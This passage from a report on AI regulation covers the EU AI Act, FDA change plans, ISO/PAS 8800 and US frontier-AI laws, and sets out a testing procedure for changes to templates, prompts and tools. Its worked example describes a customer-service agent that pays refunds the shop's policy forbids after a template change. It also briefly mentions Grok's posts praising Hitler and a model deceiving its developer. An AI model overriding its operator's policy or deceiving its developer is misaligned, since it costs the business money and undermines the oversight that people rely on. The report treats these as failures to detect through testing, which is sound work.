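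ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) is a voluntary specification on AI and safety for road vehicles. Its August 2024 draft has one clause on data and another on architecture and development measures. The input side therefore gets its own evidence, but that evidence supports a single safety argument. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example with an object detector and produces an argument for the whole AI system, not a certificate for its data.

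The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed method for handling change. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future updates together with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and validated, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance is not legally binding, but the exemption covers only changes that follow the authorised plan.

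Such a plan can cover the input side, for example making a program compatible with CT scanners from additional manufacturers, as a 2019 FDA discussion paper described. Given the five-scanner study of breast tumours, the plan should test decision thresholds as well as how well the model ranks patients.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers both AI systems and general-purpose models (scope article, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its most demanding rules are for *high-risk* systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones these rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Aviation keeps its own approval process, but its regulators must take the Act's requirements into account (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI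 Act*).

Article 10, on data governance, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Other articles cover live input. Article 15 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within it or its surroundings. Article 26 makes deployers, the organisations that use a system, responsible for ensuring that any input data they control is relevant and representative. A hospital that enters weights in pounds into a system designed for kilograms could therefore be answerable, even if the developer complied with Article 10. No article requires a separate certificate for the run-time pipeline.

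The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, has most of the duties. Article 25 also requires suppliers of tools and components to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it needs, similar to the contracts between components described earlier. The 2026 regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. The exemption probably covers much of the software in this report's examples, including OpenCV and vLLM, so a provider that uses them has to find their faults itself.

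A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A change to any part of the system can qualify, including a new template or tokenizer. The definition also implies some testing after every unplanned change, because a provider can hardly know whether the change affects compliance without checking.

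A new system prompt can bring a product under the high-risk rules. Suppose a company writes a prompt that makes a general chatbot rank job applicants. The weights are the same, but the intended purpose is now on the high-risk list, and under Article 25 the company counts as the provider because it changed that purpose.

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. The operator must then meet all of those requirements, including the conformity assessment, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. Operators of older systems therefore have a reason to leave a known pipeline fault alone, since a large enough repair might end the exemption.

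### Laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the most powerful models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same threshold and take effect on 1 January 2027. All three place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

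The duties apply to the developer and its model, not the deployed product. In New York, companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that only serves another developer's model therefore has no duties under the RAISE Act, even if it uses a broken chat template.

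Developers must publish a new transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The three laws leave large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. None of the laws' definitions or reporting duties mentions system prompts, tokenizers or tool interfaces.

The more natural reading of the California and New York laws is that none of the three pipeline changes requires a new report unless the developer's own framework makes it a trigger. The laws' examples of modifications are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which change the weights. On this reading, Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 required no new report. A tokenizer could still be considered part of the model, because both states define an AI model broadly as an "engineered or machine-based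 system" that generates outputs from its input.

Incident reports depend on harm rather than modification, so a pipeline fault could trigger one. But the threshold is very high, and a repeat of Grok's praise for Hitler would not ordinarily meet it. A critical safety incident involves an injury or death, damage of more than $1 billion, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

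The laws do rely on fault attribution in one respect. They exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. New York also lets developers argue that another person or factor was responsible. A developer would struggle to use the exclusion after an interaction like the 22-point drop, because the failure occurred only when the new model and the new pipeline were used together.

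Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its framework and met the law's other transparency duties, and assesses its internal controls, but the law does not require the auditor to test a deployed product. Pipeline tests can still become enforceable if a developer commits to them in its framework. For example, a large developer in New York that promises to repeat its refusal tests after every change to the system prompt, but doesn't, risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The risk of these penalties also gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

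| Rules | Is the input side assessed separately? | Who is answerable? | What triggers reassessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Data management is a separate step towards one approval | The company seeking approval | Depends on how aviation rules classify the design change |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data has its own clause within one safety argument | Manufacturer and suppliers, by agreement | Left to vehicle-approval rules |
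| FDA guidance | No, but a change plan can cover new inputs | Device manufacturer | A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| EU AI Act | Training data has its own article, but live input does not | Provider, and deployers for input they control | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Developer of the model | A new or "substantially modified" model |

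### Recording what was tested

None of these regimes gives operators a detailed procedure for keeping a certificate valid through weekly software updates. Operators can build their own procedure from a record of the tested configuration, a list of the tests each kind of change requires, and gradual releases.

The record should cover every artefact that can change the output:

- the weights, tokenizer, chat template and system prompt
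- tool descriptions, schemas and permissions
- preprocessing code and the versions of its libraries
- document collections and search indexes
- the server, its kernels, numerical precision and sampling settings
- the harness, parsers and safety filters

For each file, the operator stores a *fingerprint*, or cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Adding one space to a template produces a completely different fingerprint. Hashing all the fingerprints together gives a single identifier for the configuration:

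configuration ID = hash(weights, tokenizer, template, prompt, tools, server, ...)

If the ID of the deployed system matches the one on the certificate, every recorded file is the same as in the tests. The operator should also store the ID with every reply so that engineers can sort complaints by the configuration each user had.

The record needs golden outputs as well as file fingerprints, because fingerprints do not show how programs work together. A correct fingerprint for Kimi K2's template, for example, would not have revealed the option that vLLM dropped. The golden outputs are the token IDs for stored conversations, the arrays for stored pictures and the replies to recorded tool calls. Some prompts contain the date or the user's name, so engineers have to fill in fixed values before comparing the prompts.

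An operator also can't fingerprint a service that another company runs. A weather tool could switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit without any change to the operator's files. The operator could catch this by replaying a few recorded calls every day and checking properties such as the unit.

### Matching tests to changes

A change should lead to tests of everything it can affect. The following table is one possible starting point.

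| What changed | First check | Further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Template or tokenizer code, with no intended effect on the input | Compare token IDs on varied stored conversations | None if the IDs match and a review of the code finds no other effect |
| Content of the template or system prompt | Compare the final text and confirm that only the intended parts differ | Paired safety and capability tests on the affected conversations |
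| Tokenizer vocabulary | Confirm that the weights were trained with it | The full set of model tests |
| Tool, schema or permission | Replay recorded calls, including ones that should fail | Agent runs with faulty results, and a review of what the tools can do together |
| Image decoder or resizing library | Compare stored arrays after every stage | Accuracy on labelled pictures if the arrays differ |
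| Camera or scanner | Measure the same object on both devices | Accuracy and decision thresholds on images from the new device |
| Server, kernels or precision | Send identical token IDs to both versions | Paired refusal tests, tool calling and long answers |
| Weights | Confirm the fingerprint | The full set of tests |

The operator should write this list before it has a particular release to approve, because engineers who have just finished an update are badly placed to decide how much testing it needs. Under an FDA change plan, the regulator likewise reviews the tests before the manufacturer makes the change. The EU's definition of a substantial modification exempts changes that the provider foresaw in the original assessment, as long as the system's purpose stays the same.

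### A template update, step by step

A shop might use an AI customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The model's developer then releases a new chat template that keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, whereas the old template deleted it. The model's weights do not change.

Only the template's fingerprint changes, so the release system holds the update and looks up the tests it needs. Engineers render 10,000 stored conversations with the old and new templates. The token IDs are identical in 7,000 of them, mostly single questions, so earlier test results still hold for those. Of the other 3,000, 2,960 differ only in the restored reasoning, as intended. In the remaining 40, the new template also drops a line break after a tool result. The engineers fix this and render the conversations again, all without running the model.

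Next they run a paired test on the kind of conversation that changed. They take 1,000 attempts to get refunds that the shop's policy forbids, each with earlier reasoning in its history, and run them through both templates at temperature 0. The agent pays 20 of the refunds with the old template and 32 with the new one. Eighteen cases change from refusal to payment and six change the other way. Reviewers who don't know which template produced which answer confirm 15 of the 18 and 5 of the 6. If the template made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time.

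The shop therefore does not release the template yet. In most of the new payments, the model had written early in the conversation that the customer seemed honest, and it later relied on that remark. The shop still wants the new template because the agent handles long conversations better with it, so it makes the refund tool reject payments above the policy limit. Because this is another change, the engineers replay the recorded tool calls and repeat the paired test against the original configuration. This time there are 4 new payments and 11 new refusals.

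The shop then releases the update gradually. Suppose it has 50,000 conversations a day and the new configuration still has a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000. A full release would produce about 50 faulty conversations on the first day, while a release to 1% of customers would produce about one every two days. But the shop needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once, which takes six days at 1% of traffic and less than a day at 10%. It could start with 1% for a day to catch obvious failures, then move to 10% for a week to look for rare ones.

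The shop should assign customers to the two versions at random and run both at the same time, so that a holiday rush affects both groups equally. It should keep each customer on one version, because switching templates halfway through a conversation creates a history that neither test covered. The trial also has to last long enough to include unusual situations, such as a customer returning to an old conversation. If something goes wrong, the shop can go back to the old configuration and check the configuration's ID to confirm that it is the version the shop tested.

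### The case against heavy re-testing

In this example, an ordinary computer can render 10,000 conversations in minutes, and the paired test needs only 2,000 runs of the agent, so both checks cost very little. A full set of tests costs much more. Moonshot AI's checks for companies that run its models take about 240 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is $720 per change, or about $374,000 a year for an operator that makes ten changes a week. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small company might stop making improvements. The estimate also leaves out the people who read the results, who may well cost more than the processors.

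More tests also produce more false alarms. If an operator runs ten independent tests after each change, and each has a 5% chance of failing by chance alone, a harmless change has a 40% chance of failing at least one. With ten harmless changes a week, false alarms would hold up about 200 a year. Engineers would probably start to dismiss the warnings, as Meta's engineers did with alerts about missing data.

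Delaying a change can be dangerous. When Grok was praising Hitler, a rule requiring a week of tests before any prompt change would have let the posts continue. Operators need an exception that lets them immediately restore a tested configuration or switch off a feature, and complete the remaining tests later. If each release is expensive, companies are also more likely to save up changes and release them together, which makes a later failure harder to diagnose.

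These are good reasons to avoid running every test after every change, but they don't justify exempting changes because they are small. xAI blamed three lines of instructions for Grok's posts. The length of an edit is a poor predictor of its effects, so the amount of testing should depend on which inputs the edit changes and how much harm a failure could do. A hospital system that recommends drug doses may need the full set of tests after almost any change to its input, while a chatbot that suggests recipes does not.

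Small losses can also add up. If each of 20 updates lowers a safety score by half a point, the system loses ten points in total, but each update may pass a test that cannot detect a drop smaller than two points. Operators can guard against this by comparing each release with the certified configuration instead of the previous release, and by running the full set of tests at fixed intervals. At the assumed price, running them monthly would cost $8,640 a year in processor time.
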